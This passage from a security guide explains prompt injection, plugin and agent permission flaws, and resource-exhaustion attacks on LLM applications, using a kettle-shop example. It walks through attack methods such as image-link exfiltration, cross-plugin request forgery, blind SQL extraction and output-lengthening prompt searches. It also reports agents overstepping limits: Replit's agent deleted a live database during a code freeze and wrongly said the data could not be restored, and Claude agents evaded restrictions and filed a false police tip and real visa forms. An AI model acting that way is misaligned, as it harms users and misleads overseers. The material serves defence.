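The simplest way to test a defence is to run a published collection of attacks against the defended system and count the successes, but the result can be misleading. Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each one. Attack success rates had been near zero in most of the original evaluations, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

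The researchers' automated attacks run in a loop. A program generates candidate texts, tries them on the defended system, scores the results and uses the best texts to produce the next batch. In one version, a language model rewrites the promising candidates. In another, the attacking model is trained on the scores. The researchers also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

Two of the defences rely on careful prompting. Spotlighting adds markers to help the model tell trusted from untrusted text, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. The researchers tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out office-style tasks while reading content that may contain injections. The benchmark's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time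 against both defences. Human participants found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against prompt sandwiching.

The attack success rates of 1% and 95% are consistent because they measure different things. Suppose a collection contains 100 attacks, and a new defence stops 99 of them. The attacks' measured success rate is then 1%. An attacker who discovers the remaining one has no reason to use the other 99, and may succeed nearly every time. The fixed test measures the average success of attacks written before the defence existed, while security depends on the best attack that somebody can find afterwards. The designers may also have built the defence with the same collection in mind.

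The adaptive figures also have limits, and a rate of 95% does not predict what will happen to a typical business. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take. Someone attacking the shop gets less feedback and may be noticed after a few dozen strange emails.

An attacker might get around the lack of feedback by practising on another model. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked across several model families and 21 of the 41 scenarios. However, they also published 95 attacks that succeeded on Qwen, a model anyone can download, but did not work on any of the closed models. Practising on a downloadable model probably helps with the general approach more than with the exact wording.

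### Lowering the odds and limiting the damage

Most companies start with a filter, often a second model that checks the first model's inputs and outputs. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* calls this the most common mitigation and judges it insufficient. The second model also processes the attacker's text, so an attacker can try to fool both models. Filters still stop careless attacks with little effort, and their alerts can reveal attempted attacks.

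Models can be trained to follow a full instruction hierarchy, in which the developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the user's outrank text from a web page or a tool. This training affects whether the model follows an instruction, so it also works for wordings that no filter lists. But filters and training only make a successful attack less likely, and the shop cannot count on a measured success rate staying accurate after an attacker has studied the defence.

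Other designs restrict what can happen when the model obeys the wrong text, since it sometimes will. If the payment code blocks refunds larger than what the customer paid, no wording can produce a €500 refund for a €39 kettle, provided the code is correct and covers every way money can be paid out. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP considers it most effective to assume that someone will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to constrain what the model may do and where its output may go.

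### The lethal trifecta

The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three abilities that are dangerous when an agent combines them: reading private data, taking in untrusted content, and communicating with the outside world. According to HackerDNA, OWASP's 2026 edition cites the trifecta as a check to make before deployment.

The shop's assistant has all three, and the attack through the review used each of them. The order database supplied an address, the review supplied the instruction, and the image link sent the address out. The shop could block this attack by leaving reviews out of the document search, although the assistant would still read untrusted text in customers' emails. Removing access to orders would make the assistant useless for refunds. The outward channel is the easiest to restrict, because the application can send replies as plain text, without images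 or links, and only to the email address on the order.

HackerDNA says that removing any one part of the trifecta closes the "high-impact exploitation path". That is roughly right for data theft, but some other attacks don't need all three parts. An injection that causes a false refund needs untrusted content and a payment tool, but no private data has to leave the shop. The hidden contract deadline in the competition could also lose the user a lot of money without the agent sending anything to anyone. A system that lacks one of the three parts therefore still needs limits on its tools and human approval for some actions.

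### Separating the plan from the data

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, proposes CaMeL, a system that separates trusted instructions from untrusted content throughout an agent. One model reads only the trusted request and writes a short program that lists the steps. Another model reads the untrusted content, but it has no tools and can only return values to the program. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks a security policy before each tool call.

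CaMeL's trusted request normally comes from the user. The shop can't trust its customers in that way, so its own procedure for damage claims would have to take the place of the request. The resulting program might look like this:

```
claim = extract(email, fields=["order_id", "problem"])
order = look_up_order(claim.order_id)
if order.customer == sender and claim.problem == "damaged":
    refund(order.id, order.total)
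```

The model without tools performs the first line, and the mail system supplies `sender`. The email cannot add a fifth line, because the program existed before any model read the email. An attacker could still make the extraction return a stranger's order number, but the comparison with `sender` would then fail. Parameterized queries protect databases in a similar way.

The values the email supplies can still be false. A customer who claims an undamaged kettle arrived cracked will get the refund, just as they might from a human employee. An injection can also distort a summary or a recommendation, because the program cannot check whether prose is fair.

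The separation makes the agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. Somebody also has to write the policies, and if they are too strict, users will get so many approval requests that they may stop reading them. The design works poorly when the untrusted text is supposed to determine the steps. For example, if a programmer tells an agent to install a package by following its instructions page, a plan written beforehand cannot contain steps that only the page describes.

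### The case for better model training

Such tasks are one reason to keep improving the models. If an agent has to take some of its instructions from a web page, only the model's judgment can separate the reasonable ones from the malicious ones. The same is true when the harm is in the text the model writes rather than in an action it takes. The recruiter's LLM that approved a candidate because of a hidden instruction made no tool call that a policy could block. A person can review the recommendation, but if the reviewer has to read every CV from scratch, the LLM saves little work.

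Models also differ enough in robustness for the choice of model to matter. The highest attack success rate in the competition was 17 times the lowest, in the same scenarios and with participants who did not know which model they were attacking. The models differed in many ways, so the contest doesn't show how much of the gap came from training against injection. But Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was both highly capable and the easiest to attack. This suggests that models don't become robust just by becoming more capable, and that developers have to work on robustness deliberately.

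Training and containment also reduce different parts of the loss:

expected loss = attempts × share that succeed × damage per success

Suppose the shop faces 1,000 attempts, of which 8.5% succeed and cause €1,000 of damage each. It loses €85,000. A model that let only 0.5% succeed would cut the loss to €5,000. Keeping the weaker model but capping each refund at the €39 the customer paid would cut it to €3,315, and combining the stronger model with the cap would cut it to €195. The cap is safer to rely on because the 0.5% rate could rise sharply once attackers adapt to the model, while each success could still take at most €39.

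## Plugin and tool exploitation

A €39 cap limits the size of each refund, but a tricked assistant could still pay hundreds of refunds or open strangers' orders. How much harm it can do depends on what its tools accept and whose authority they use. Two OWASP categories cover these problems, Insecure Plugin Design (LLM07:2023) and Excessive Agency (LLM03:2026). Insecure Plugin Design is no longer on the list, but developers can make the same mistakes just as easily with today's tools.

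### Five flaws in plugin design

OWASP's *LLM07* deals with plugins that developers write themselves, and leaves other companies' plugins to the supply-chain category. It describes five flaws.

A plugin may take all its parameters in one text field. If the shop's refund tool received the sentence "refund 39 on order 48213, cracked", its code would have to work out which number was the order and which was the amount before it could check either. OWASP links this design to limited context windows, presumably because describing every parameter precisely uses up tokens. In one of OWASP's attack scenarios, an attacker sends carefully chosen text to such a field, learns from the error messages which software the plugin uses, and exploits a known flaw in that software to run code.

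A plugin may accept a configuration string that changes how the tool works instead of what it looks up. OWASP's example is a search tool whose input includes the address of the document store. An attacker could change the name or host in that address so that a tool meant for product manuals searches the personnel files instead. Similarly, if a weather plugin accepts any web address, an attacker can substitute their own server and choose the text returned to the model.

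A plugin may accept raw SQL or program code, so that the model writes commands instead of filling in values.

A plugin may check that a user has logged in but not whether that user is allowed to use a given tool. Any logged-in customer could then run the function that employees use to change prices.

Finally, a plugin may treat everything the model sends as the user's request. In OWASP's scenario, an indirect injection leads the model to call a code-management plugin, which transfers a programmer's repositories to a new owner and locks the programmer out. The programmer had authority to make the transfer but did not request it.

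### An order search that accepts raw SQL

The shop's developer wants the assistant to answer questions such as "which of my November orders haven't arrived?" It is hard to anticipate every question, so the developer lets the model write the condition that selects the rows:

```
def search_orders(condition):
    return database.execute(
        "SELECT id, name, address, item, total FROM orders WHERE " + condition)
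```

For a legitimate question, the model might write `customer_id = 7031 AND status = 'shipped'`, and the tool works well. OWASP's attack scenarios include a plugin with nearly the same design, which appends externally supplied conditions to its own SQL.

The tool exposes every order in the table, because only the text the model writes restricts it to one customer. This can leak data even without an attacker. If a customer asks whether kettle orders are running late, the model may write a condition about kettles and leave out the customer number. The names and addresses of everyone who bought a kettle then enter the context window, and the model may repeat some of them in its reply.

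An attacker can also reach other tables. An SQL condition can contain a subquery, so it can test any data that the tool's database account can read. Even if the tool returned only order numbers, each call could answer one yes-or-no question, depending on whether an order came back. Suppose another table holds eight-character gift-card codes, where each character is one of 36 letters and digits. Six yes-or-no questions can distinguish up to 64 possibilities, so six calls are enough to identify each character and 48 are enough to read a whole code. An agent could make that many calls in a few minutes.

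Some database software runs several commands from one string, so if the tool's account has write permission, the text could change or delete records as well as read them. A condition that is slow to evaluate could also hold up the database for the shop's other customers.

A parameterized query cannot repair this tool as it stands, because a slot holds a value and the condition is part of the command. Searching the condition for dangerous words doesn't work either. The condition that selects everybody's kettle orders contains no dangerous words. The developer has to replace the free text with parameters that have fixed meanings:

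```
def search_orders(session, status, placed_after, limit):
    if status not in ("paid", "shipped", "delivered", "returned"):
        raise ValueError("unknown status")
    start = date.fromisoformat(placed_after)
    if type(limit) is not int or not 1 <= limit <= 20:
        raise ValueError("limit must be a whole number from 1 to 20")
    return database.execute(
        "SELECT id, item, total FROM orders "
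        "WHERE customer_id = ? AND status = ? AND placed >= ? "
        "ORDER BY placed DESC LIMIT ?",
        [session.customer_id, status, start, limit])
```

The model supplies a status, a date and a limit. The function rejects the request unless the status is on the list, the date is a date, and the limit is a whole number between 1 and 20. These checks catch the model's mistakes as well as attacks, and the model can use the error message to correct its request.

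The condition on `customer_id` checks ownership using a value from `session`, which the application creates and the model cannot change. Even a completely hijacked model could therefore obtain only the current customer's orders, 20 at a time. The new function also leaves out names and addresses, since the assistant doesn't need them to answer questions about deliveries. Without an address in its context window, the model could not have leaked one in response to the malicious review in the previous section.

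This protection depends on the application knowing who the customer is. Email sender addresses are easy to forge, so the shop should create the session only after the customer signs in through a link.

The typed tool is less flexible. A customer who wants to see only orders above €30 must wait for the developer to add a parameter or rely on the model to filter the results. For some users, such as an analyst who explores sales data all day, a fixed set of parameters would be too restrictive. OWASP suggests a second layer that parses free-form requests into typed calls and validates those calls. Another option is to enforce ownership inside the database. PostgreSQL, for example, can attach a rule to a table that limits which rows each account sees, regardless of the query. The analyst's tool could then accept SQL and run it through an account that can read sales figures but not customers' names.

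### The three causes of excessive agency

A tool with strict parameters can still do something the application doesn't need. This is a case of Excessive Agency. Infosecurity Magazine lists its three main causes as excessive functionality, permissions and autonomy. In *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, a commentary from the security company Akamai, Meiri (2026) connects the category's higher rank with the growing number of applications that choose and call tools themselves.

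Excessive functionality means that the model can request actions outside its task. The shop might install a ready-made mailbox connector so that the assistant can read complaints, but the connector may also be able to forward and delete messages. A wrong output could destroy the evidence for a customer's claim. The shop can prevent this by giving the model only the reading function. A separate reply function can take the recipient from the order record, so that the model never sets the address.

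A tool has excessive permissions when its account in another system allows more than the tool needs. The order search only reads three columns, but it might log in with an account that can also edit prices and read the payroll. The model has no function for either, but a programming error in the tool or a stolen password would expose both. The shop should give the tool its own database account with read access to only those three columns and the ones it filters on. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a security vendor's guide, describes a real attack on an agent that used MCP to access GitHub, where programmers store code. The attack exposed private repositories because the agent held a broad access token. According to Cycode, the same hijack with a narrow, read-only token would have been a much smaller incident.

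Excessive autonomy means the application carries out a consequential action without an independent check. Suppose a customer sends a photograph of a broken €400 espresso machine and the assistant pays the refund at once. The assistant needs the refund function, and its account needs permission to pay, but the photograph can be fake or the model can misread it. The shop could require an employee's approval for refunds above €100, or hold the payment for a day so someone can cancel it.

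The three fixes support one another, but none can replace the others. Removing the delete function from a mailbox tool doesn't remove the account's permission to delete mail, and a tool using a tightly restricted account can still issue a refund that a person would have refused.

### A refund tool under an administrator's account

A refund tool might accept only a whole number for the order and an amount of money with two decimal places, but always connect to the payment system as the shop's administrator.

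An email with injected instructions leads the model to request a refund of €39.00 on order 48214, the stranger's order from the earlier lookup example. Both values have the right type, and the amount is within the cap. The payment system checks the administrator's permissions, which allow refunds on any order, so the payment goes through.

The tool is a confused deputy, meaning a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its legitimate access. Embrace the Red's 2023 blog post *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* compares this to a long-standing attack on web browsers. A malicious page makes the visitor's browser send a request to the home router to change its firewall settings. The router accepts the request because it comes from inside the home network, and it has no way to check whether the owner wanted the change. Strict types don't prevent either attack, because the forged request is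 well formed.

With 10,000 orders still eligible for refunds, at an average of €39, an attacker who hijacked one conversation could use the administrator's account to refund €390,000. The payment system returns money to the card that paid, so the attacker would not collect most of it, but the shop would still lose it. Every refund would appear in the logs under the same administrator's name. Cycode points out that shared credentials make it impossible to attribute an agent's actions or to revoke one agent's access separately. If the shop disabled the administrator's key, all refunds would stop.

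Per-user authorization ties the tool's authority to the customer it is serving:

```
def refund(session, order_id, amount):
    order = database.get_order(order_id)
    if order is None or order.customer_id != session.customer_id:
        raise PermissionError("no such order for this customer")
    if not 0 < amount <= order.paid - order.refunded:
        raise ValueError("amount exceeds what is left to refund")
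    payments.refund(order_id, amount, credential=session.refund_token)
```

The first check rejects order 48214. The second prevents refunds from totalling more than the customer paid, even if they are split into several small ones. Real code would also lock the order record, since two simultaneous requests could otherwise both pass before either changed the total. The last line replaces the administrator's key with a token that covers only this customer's orders, so the payment system can reject a stranger's order even if a later programmer accidentally removes the first check.

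The token should expire quickly, perhaps ten minutes after the customer signs in, and the shop should be able to cancel it sooner. Dave Hayes, vice president of product at the identity company FusionAuth, told ReversingLabs that agents' credentials should be short-lived and revocable, and should reach only what the agent strictly needs. Expiry mainly limits what a thief can do with a stolen token and offers little protection against an injection, which can act within seconds. An injection could also cause more damage if the model could read the token, so the application should keep it out of the context window.

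Like CaMeL, these measures don't stop a customer from lying about an intact kettle. To prevent that fraud, the shop has to ask for the kettle back or have someone examine the claim.

### One ChatGPT plugin triggering another

In 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who writes Embrace the Red, demonstrated a confused deputy in ChatGPT's plugin system. He first noticed that a web page could make ChatGPT search for flights through Expedia's plugin, although the user had only asked it to open the page. A flight search is fairly harmless, so Rehberger looked for a plugin with access to private data. Zapier, a service that connects other applications, offered one that could read a user's email.

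1. The attacker put instructions on a web page.
2. The victim asked ChatGPT to open the page with a browsing plugin.
3. Following the page's text, ChatGPT called Zapier's plugin and obtained the victim's latest email.
4. ChatGPT summarised the email and added the summary to the end of a web address on the attacker's server.
5. It called the browsing plugin again to open that address, which delivered the summary to the attacker.

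Rehberger called the method cross-plugin request forgery. The victim had authorized Zapier's plugin to read the email, and neither plugin had to malfunction. The flaw was treating every call from ChatGPT as the victim's own request, which is the fifth flaw on OWASP's list. A journalist confirmed the basic effect in the Tom's Hardware article *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More*. When a copied article contained hidden text mentioning a flight, ChatGPT summarised the article correctly and then launched a second plugin without asking permission.

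Rehberger demonstrated the attack only as a proof of concept. Zapier fixed its side by requiring users to be authenticated when they confirmed actions. Without that requirement, an attacker who controlled the conversation could have told ChatGPT to click the confirmation link. Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* records that OpenAI added guidance on user confirmation for plugin developers. OpenAI later removed a vulnerable plugin, Chat with Code, from its store.

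Requiring confirmation only for actions that change something is not enough. Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* explains why reading is dangerous too. In the browser version of the attack, the malicious page can usually send a forged request but not see the reply. ChatGPT, however, read the reply into its context window and had several ways to send the contents elsewhere. Data from a read-only tool can therefore leak if another tool can send it out.

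### Human approval

Zapier's repair had a drawback. In the OpenAI forum thread *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery*, plugin developer Saif wrote that making users visit a website to approve each request worsened their experience, and asked whether others had found a middle ground.

Frequent requests also cause approval fatigue, the loss of attention that can undermine CaMeL's approvals. Suppose the shop's assistant handles 200 emails a day, looks up one order for each and pays 40 refunds. Approving all 240 tool calls at 30 seconds each would take an employee two hours. Approving only the refunds would take 20 minutes. But if one refund in 1,000 resulted from an attack, the employee would see a bad one about every 25 days, after approving hundreds of good ones.

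A threshold lets the employee concentrate on the larger refunds. If 5% of refunds exceed €100, the employee has two to examine each day and can look at the photographs and the customer's history. Attackers who discover the threshold will stay below it, so the shop also needs a limit on the total. Forty refunds averaging €39 come to €1,560 a day, and the application could pause automatic refunds at €2,500. A mass attack would then cost the shop at most €2,500 a day before somebody had to review the refunds, compared with the €390,000 within reach of the administrator's account. A busy day after Christmas might also trigger the pause and make some honest customers wait longer for their money.

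If the model writes the description on the approval screen, a hijacked model can mislead the employee by labelling a payment to a stranger "routine refund for damaged kettle". Cycode recommends showing the raw action instead of the agent's summary, and recording both what the person saw and what the software did. The shop's screen should take the order number, amount and recipient from the request that the payment system will receive. The software must then execute exactly that request, so that the model can't change the amount after approval.

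Even a good approval screen cannot make every decision easy. An employee can see that an amount is too high, but a programmer may be unable to predict what a thousand lines of database commands will do. For such actions, a trial run on a copy of the data is more informative than a request for permission.

### Replit's deleted database

In an accident in July 2025, an AI agent with direct access to live data deleted a user's database. The user, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building a web application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish blog post that quotes an interview with Replit's chief executive, says Lemkin had built the application entirely on Replit and had worked with the agent for nine days before the deletion. According to Cycode, the database held records on more than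 1,200 executives.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. Tom's Hardware quotes the agent as saying that it had violated explicit instructions and "panicked instead of thinking". This explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because the model produced it when Lemkin asked and may have had no reliable record of how it had arrived at the command.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted data from the live production database and that this "should never be possible". The freeze seems to have been only an instruction in the conversation, which left the agent's database access unchanged. In OWASP's terms, the agent had excessive permissions and enough autonomy to run a destructive command without approval.

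The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but LatestLY reproduces his post reporting that the rollback had worked. The Stack dismisses much of the uproar as a social media storm and blames Lemkin for believing the model. That is fair about the lasting damage, since the data came back, but it doesn't excuse the access that made the deletion possible. A user in a hurry might also have given up on data that was still there. Information about backups should come directly from the backup system rather than from the model.

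Fortune (2025) reports that Replit introduced automatic separation between development and production databases, improved its rollback system and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change code. NDTV adds that Masad promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. The separation is the strongest of these changes because it works even when the model fails to follow an instruction. The planning mode removes unnecessary functions, but only while the user stays in it, and better rollback limits the damage if both of these protections fail.

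### Claude on live websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, also without an attacker, in which Claude models exploited software flaws, submitted sensitive forms, got around access restrictions and used link shorteners to evade a limit on a web tool. The company says the cases had minimal real-world impact.

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for sending tips to the police. Claude wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page gave no description, and submitted the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions had forbidden logins, new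 accounts, personal data, purchases and destructive submissions, but had not forbidden submitting forms.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that police found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and that it had never reached investigators. The practical damage was therefore small, but a tip that passed the spam filter could have wasted detectives' time or led them to question an innocent person. Anthropic didn't discover the submission until 28 September, 72 days later. The police called the delay in finding and reporting it unacceptable.

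*Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports the second case, in which Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department in May and August after practice versions of the site failed to load. The agents could reach both the practice site and the real one, so when the practice site failed, they submitted applications to the real one.

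Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping. It thinks the false tip was different, and that Claude was producing example content without trying to mislead anyone. A network rule could have stopped the submissions in either case. Browsers usually submit forms with a different kind of request from the one that opens a page, and the test environment could have blocked those requests to every site outside an approved list. The rule would also block harmless searches on some sites, but it wouldn't require anyone to foresee police tip forms.

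As a broader fix, Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. It is also changing its training and moving internal agents to infrastructure with stronger containment. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's new tooling blocked all of the described cases in testing. This result is encouraging, but it is limited because Anthropic already knew those cases when it ran the test.

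Some of the incidents show that restricting an agent's own credentials may not be enough. In one, Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server directly. The tokens would have worked even if Anthropic had given the agent no credentials. The website's operator had to protect its server, while Anthropic could only limit which addresses the agent could reach and what kinds of request it could send.

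### Restrictions and self-repair

Larry Maccherone accepts in principle OWASP's advice to contain damage, but he objects to restricting agents. He told ReversingLabs that the industry will respond to the advice by adding gates, approval steps and policy engines. People can review ordinary software before release because it is fixed, but an agent produces its behaviour anew each time it runs, and Maccherone argues that nobody can approve behaviour that does not yet exist. He would rather invest in feedback that detects failures quickly, finds their causes and lets the system adapt, though an agent cannot adapt if it cannot change anything.

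Hayes answers that permissions determine what a fooled model may do, and that permissions can be deterministic even though the model is not. The refund function's developer, for example, doesn't have to predict what the model will write, because the function checks each request when it arrives and always returns the same result for a request involving a stranger's order. Maccherone's argument is therefore strong against reviewing an agent once and declaring it safe, but much weaker against checks that run with every action.

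Deterministic checks can still enforce the wrong rule. Willison (2026) describes a restriction on the tool that Claude's chat application uses to open web pages. It was meant to stop the model from sending out private data in a web address the model had made up, and it reliably blocked the obvious attempt. Ayush Paul found that the tool could also follow certain links it found in pages, so the rule, though correctly applied, permitted more than its designers realised. Finding such gaps takes testing and monitoring, the kind of feedback Maccherone wants.

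The false police tip went unnoticed for 72 days, which also supports his argument. A faster alarm might have led Anthropic to tighten the test before the State Department received its August applications. But feedback only helps after the first failure, and some failures are irreversible. If an agent publishes customers' addresses, the shop can't make them private again, even if it prevents another leak.

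A repair agent can have broad permissions in development and narrow ones in production. Replit separates the two databases, so an agent can rewrite code, break things and try again on a development copy. Passing automated tests or getting a person's approval can then be a condition for the change to go live. Pete Pickerill, a co-founder of the database-software company Liquibase, told ReversingLabs that this verification has to happen outside the model when agents touch production systems.

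The separation slows repairs, and Maccherone's objection is strongest when repairs are urgent. If the shop's refund service fails at night, waiting for an employee could be worse than letting an agent act. The shop could let the agent restart the service, return to the previous version or switch off a faulty tool, since people can easily undo those actions. It should not let the agent edit its own permissions, even to fix a fault. Otherwise, an attacker whose injection reached the repair agent could use that ability to remove the limits on refunds.

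## Resource exhaustion in a single model call

A customer can still run up the shop's bill for model calls even when refunds are limited. OWASP classifies this problem as LLM06:2026, Unbounded Consumption, which covers applications that let users or agents trigger model use without effective limits.

### What one call consumes

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides a model call into two stages, prefill and decode. During prefill, the model processes the whole input in one pass. During decode, it generates the output one token at a time, with a pass through the model for each token. A 500-token reply therefore takes about 500 passes, even if the question was a single line. The reply ends when the model generates an end marker or reaches a maximum length, so the application can measure the input's length before the call but not the output's.

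Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The user may never see this text, but the model generates it the same way as the answer, and providers charge for it. eesel's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*, a software vendor's guide, lists thinking tokens at the output rate. The shop could therefore pay for several thousand output tokens to send a customer a one-sentence reply.

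A call also occupies memory on the accelerator, the specialised chip that runs the model. For every token in the context, the model stores intermediate results called keys and values, which it consults when generating later tokens. This key-value cache saves the model from recomputing them at each step, but it grows with every token. Suppose a model has 80 layers, each of which stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, and each key or value consists of 128 two-byte numbers:

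2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token

A call with 3,500 tokens would then need about 1.1 GB, and one with 100,000 tokens about 33 GB. The larger figure is about half the memory of the 64 GB chips that Li and colleagues used in some tests. A few calls of that size could fill a chip and leave other users waiting, even if the operator pays nothing per token.

### What one call costs

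An application that rents a model pays according to a simple formula:

```
cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price
```

The output tokens include any reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. If the shop sends 3,000 tokens and the model generates 300 tokens of reasoning and 200 of reply, the call costs

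3,000 × $10/1,000,000 + 500 × $50/1,000,000 = $0.03 + $0.025 = $0.055

The most expensive standard text call is much larger. GPT-6 Astra has a context window of 1,050,000 tokens and can generate up to 128,000. Since the window has to hold the output too, that leaves room for 922,000 input tokens. Above 272,000 input tokens, OpenAI doubles the input price and multiplies the output price by 1.5 for the whole request. The call then costs

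922,000 × $20/1,000,000 + 128,000 × $75/1,000,000 = $18.44 + $9.60 = $28.04

This is about 510 times the cost of the ordinary call. To reach that cost, a customer would need both a very long attachment and a way to make the model write a very long response, but the attachment alone can be expensive. At 500 tokens a page, a 400-page manual is 200,000 tokens, which would add $2 to the bill.

A limit on requests per minute doesn't prevent this. Suppose the shop allows each customer ten requests a minute. Ten ordinary calls cost $0.55, while ten of the largest cost $280.40. If one customer kept up that rate for a day, the ordinary calls would cost about $790 and the largest about $404,000, although the provider's own limits on the account would probably stop the largest calls much earlier.

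Limiting a customer's simultaneous calls is more effective because expensive calls are slow. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Claude Opus 5 generates 52.8 tokens per second. At that speed, a 128,000-token response takes 40 minutes, so a customer starting ten such calls a minute would soon have about 400 running. A limit of two at a time would allow about 71 a day, costing roughly $2,000. That is still far too much for a kettle shop, so it also needs to limit the size of each call. Capping calls at 10,000 input and 2,000 output tokens would keep the cost of each to at most $0.20.

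### From Model Denial of Service to Unbounded Consumption

OWASP's entry LLM04:2023 concentrated on the input. Four of its six common examples involve filling or exceeding the context window, and none involves provoking an unusually long answer. Some of these examples seem dated, because a model cannot process an input larger than its window. The application or provider has to shorten or reject such an input, and rejecting it takes very little compute.

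OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* broadened the category to any application that allows excessive and uncontrolled model use. It named denial of wallet, in which an attacker runs up the victim's usage bill, and added three ways to steal a model or information about it. Invicti reports that OWASP reframed the category for LLM06:2026 around cost asymmetry and the resources drained by reasoning models, which can turn a short, cheap message into a long, expensive answer.

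The category now covers three kinds of harm. Loss of availability, where other users wait or get errors, is the main danger for a company that runs a model on its own hardware, because its monthly cost stays the same but its capacity is limited. Denial of wallet mainly threatens companies that pay by the token. The provider may have enough capacity to serve every malicious request promptly, so the company might notice nothing until the bill arrives.

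A spending limit can turn a financial loss into a loss of service. If the shop stops calling the model after spending $50 in a day, an attacker can use up the $50 and leave honest customers without an assistant. The shop could reserve part of the budget for customers with recent orders, or let employees answer emails once the budget is gone.

The third harm is model extraction, or cloning a model from its answers. OWASP includes it because all three harms depend on an application allowing excessive queries. Quotas slow extraction, and monitoring for unusual use may reveal it.

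But extraction doesn't require expensive calls. Someone who buys 100,000 ordinary answers at $0.055 each pays the model's owner $5,500. The service stays fast and the owner may even make a profit on the calls, while the buyer obtains training data for a competing model. The cost formula doesn't measure this loss, and a cap on answer length would hardly reduce it. OWASP's recommended defences against extraction include restricting access to a model's token probabilities, which can help an attacker copy the model, and watermarking outputs to detect unauthorized use.

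Extraction therefore fits poorly with the other two harms, especially now that the category emphasises cost asymmetry. It would fit better with the theft of model files, where OWASP placed it in 2023 under Model Theft. A team that keeps OWASP's grouping should still record extraction separately, because an application can pass every test of its spending limits and still be easy to copy. The shop, which rents a general-purpose model, has much less to lose from extraction than the model's maker.

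### Making a model write too much

Research on these attacks predates chatbots. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to work on image classifiers in 2020 and to *Sponge Examples* (2021), which showed that specially chosen inputs could greatly increase a neural network's energy use. Attacks on translation systems soon followed. Small changes to an input sentence delayed the marker that ends the output, so the system kept generating text until it reached its maximum length.

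If an LLM had a constant probability q of ending its answer at each step, its average answer would be 1/q tokens long. Lowering q from 1% to 0.1% would lengthen the average answer from 100 tokens to 1,000. Real models don't have a constant q, but the example shows why a small change in the chance of stopping can have a large effect on how much compute a call uses.

Zhang and colleagues divide the results into overthinking and unbounded drift. In overthinking, the model stays on the task and eventually stops, but adds needless reasoning or detail. In unbounded drift, it loses track of the task or falls into a loop that it may not leave. Most attacks on general LLMs in the survey assume access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. If the shop uses an open-weight model, an attacker can download it and prepare the attack on another computer without leaving any trace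 in the shop's logs.

*Chatter Attack*, by Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026), uses the model's weights to search for a 20-token prefix, mostly gibberish, to put before an ordinary question. The search favours prefixes that make the model open its answer with a short phrase expressing doubt, keep referring back to that phrase, and remain uncertain about what to write next. At each step, the weights show which token substitutions are likely to help.

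On 100 school maths problems, the attack lengthened the average output of a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 from 424 tokens to 13,346, a factor of 31.5. When the question was how much a babysitter earns in 50 minutes at $12 an hour, the model treated the gibberish as the name of an encryption method and speculated about it until it reached the 16,384-token limit. Output on the same problems grew much less for the other two models in the main experiment, by a factor of about 8 for gpt-oss-20b and 3 for QwQ-32B.

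Miao and colleagues also developed a version that doesn't use the weights, which lengthened the small DeepSeek model's output 18.5 times. It still calculates its score from token probabilities, which Li and colleagues note that popular commercial interfaces typically don't provide. Against the much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, accessed through its online service, this version increased output on school maths from 240 tokens to 2,860, about 12 times. On three harder benchmarks, the increase was only 2.6 to 3.2 times. These smaller multiples can still cost more, because the attack added over 9,300 tokens per task on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computing tasks, compared with 2,620 on school maths.

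### Attacks through an ordinary interface

ThinkTrap needs only the ability to send text and see how long the answer is.

1. A program generates several random lists of 20 numbers.
2. It converts each list into a 20-token prompt, using the vocabulary of a public model.
3. It sends the prompts to the target and records the length of each answer.
4. It generates new lists that resemble the ones with the longest answers, and repeats the process.

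The attack is cheap because it searches over only 20 numbers. A direct search over a 100-token prompt for a large model could involve more than 400,000. Li and colleagues tried the method on eight models in mid-2025 and counted an attack as successful if the answer reached 4,096 tokens. For four of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, the search needed a budget of only 10,000 tokens, which cost about $0.10 for Gemini and $0.02 for DeepSeek.

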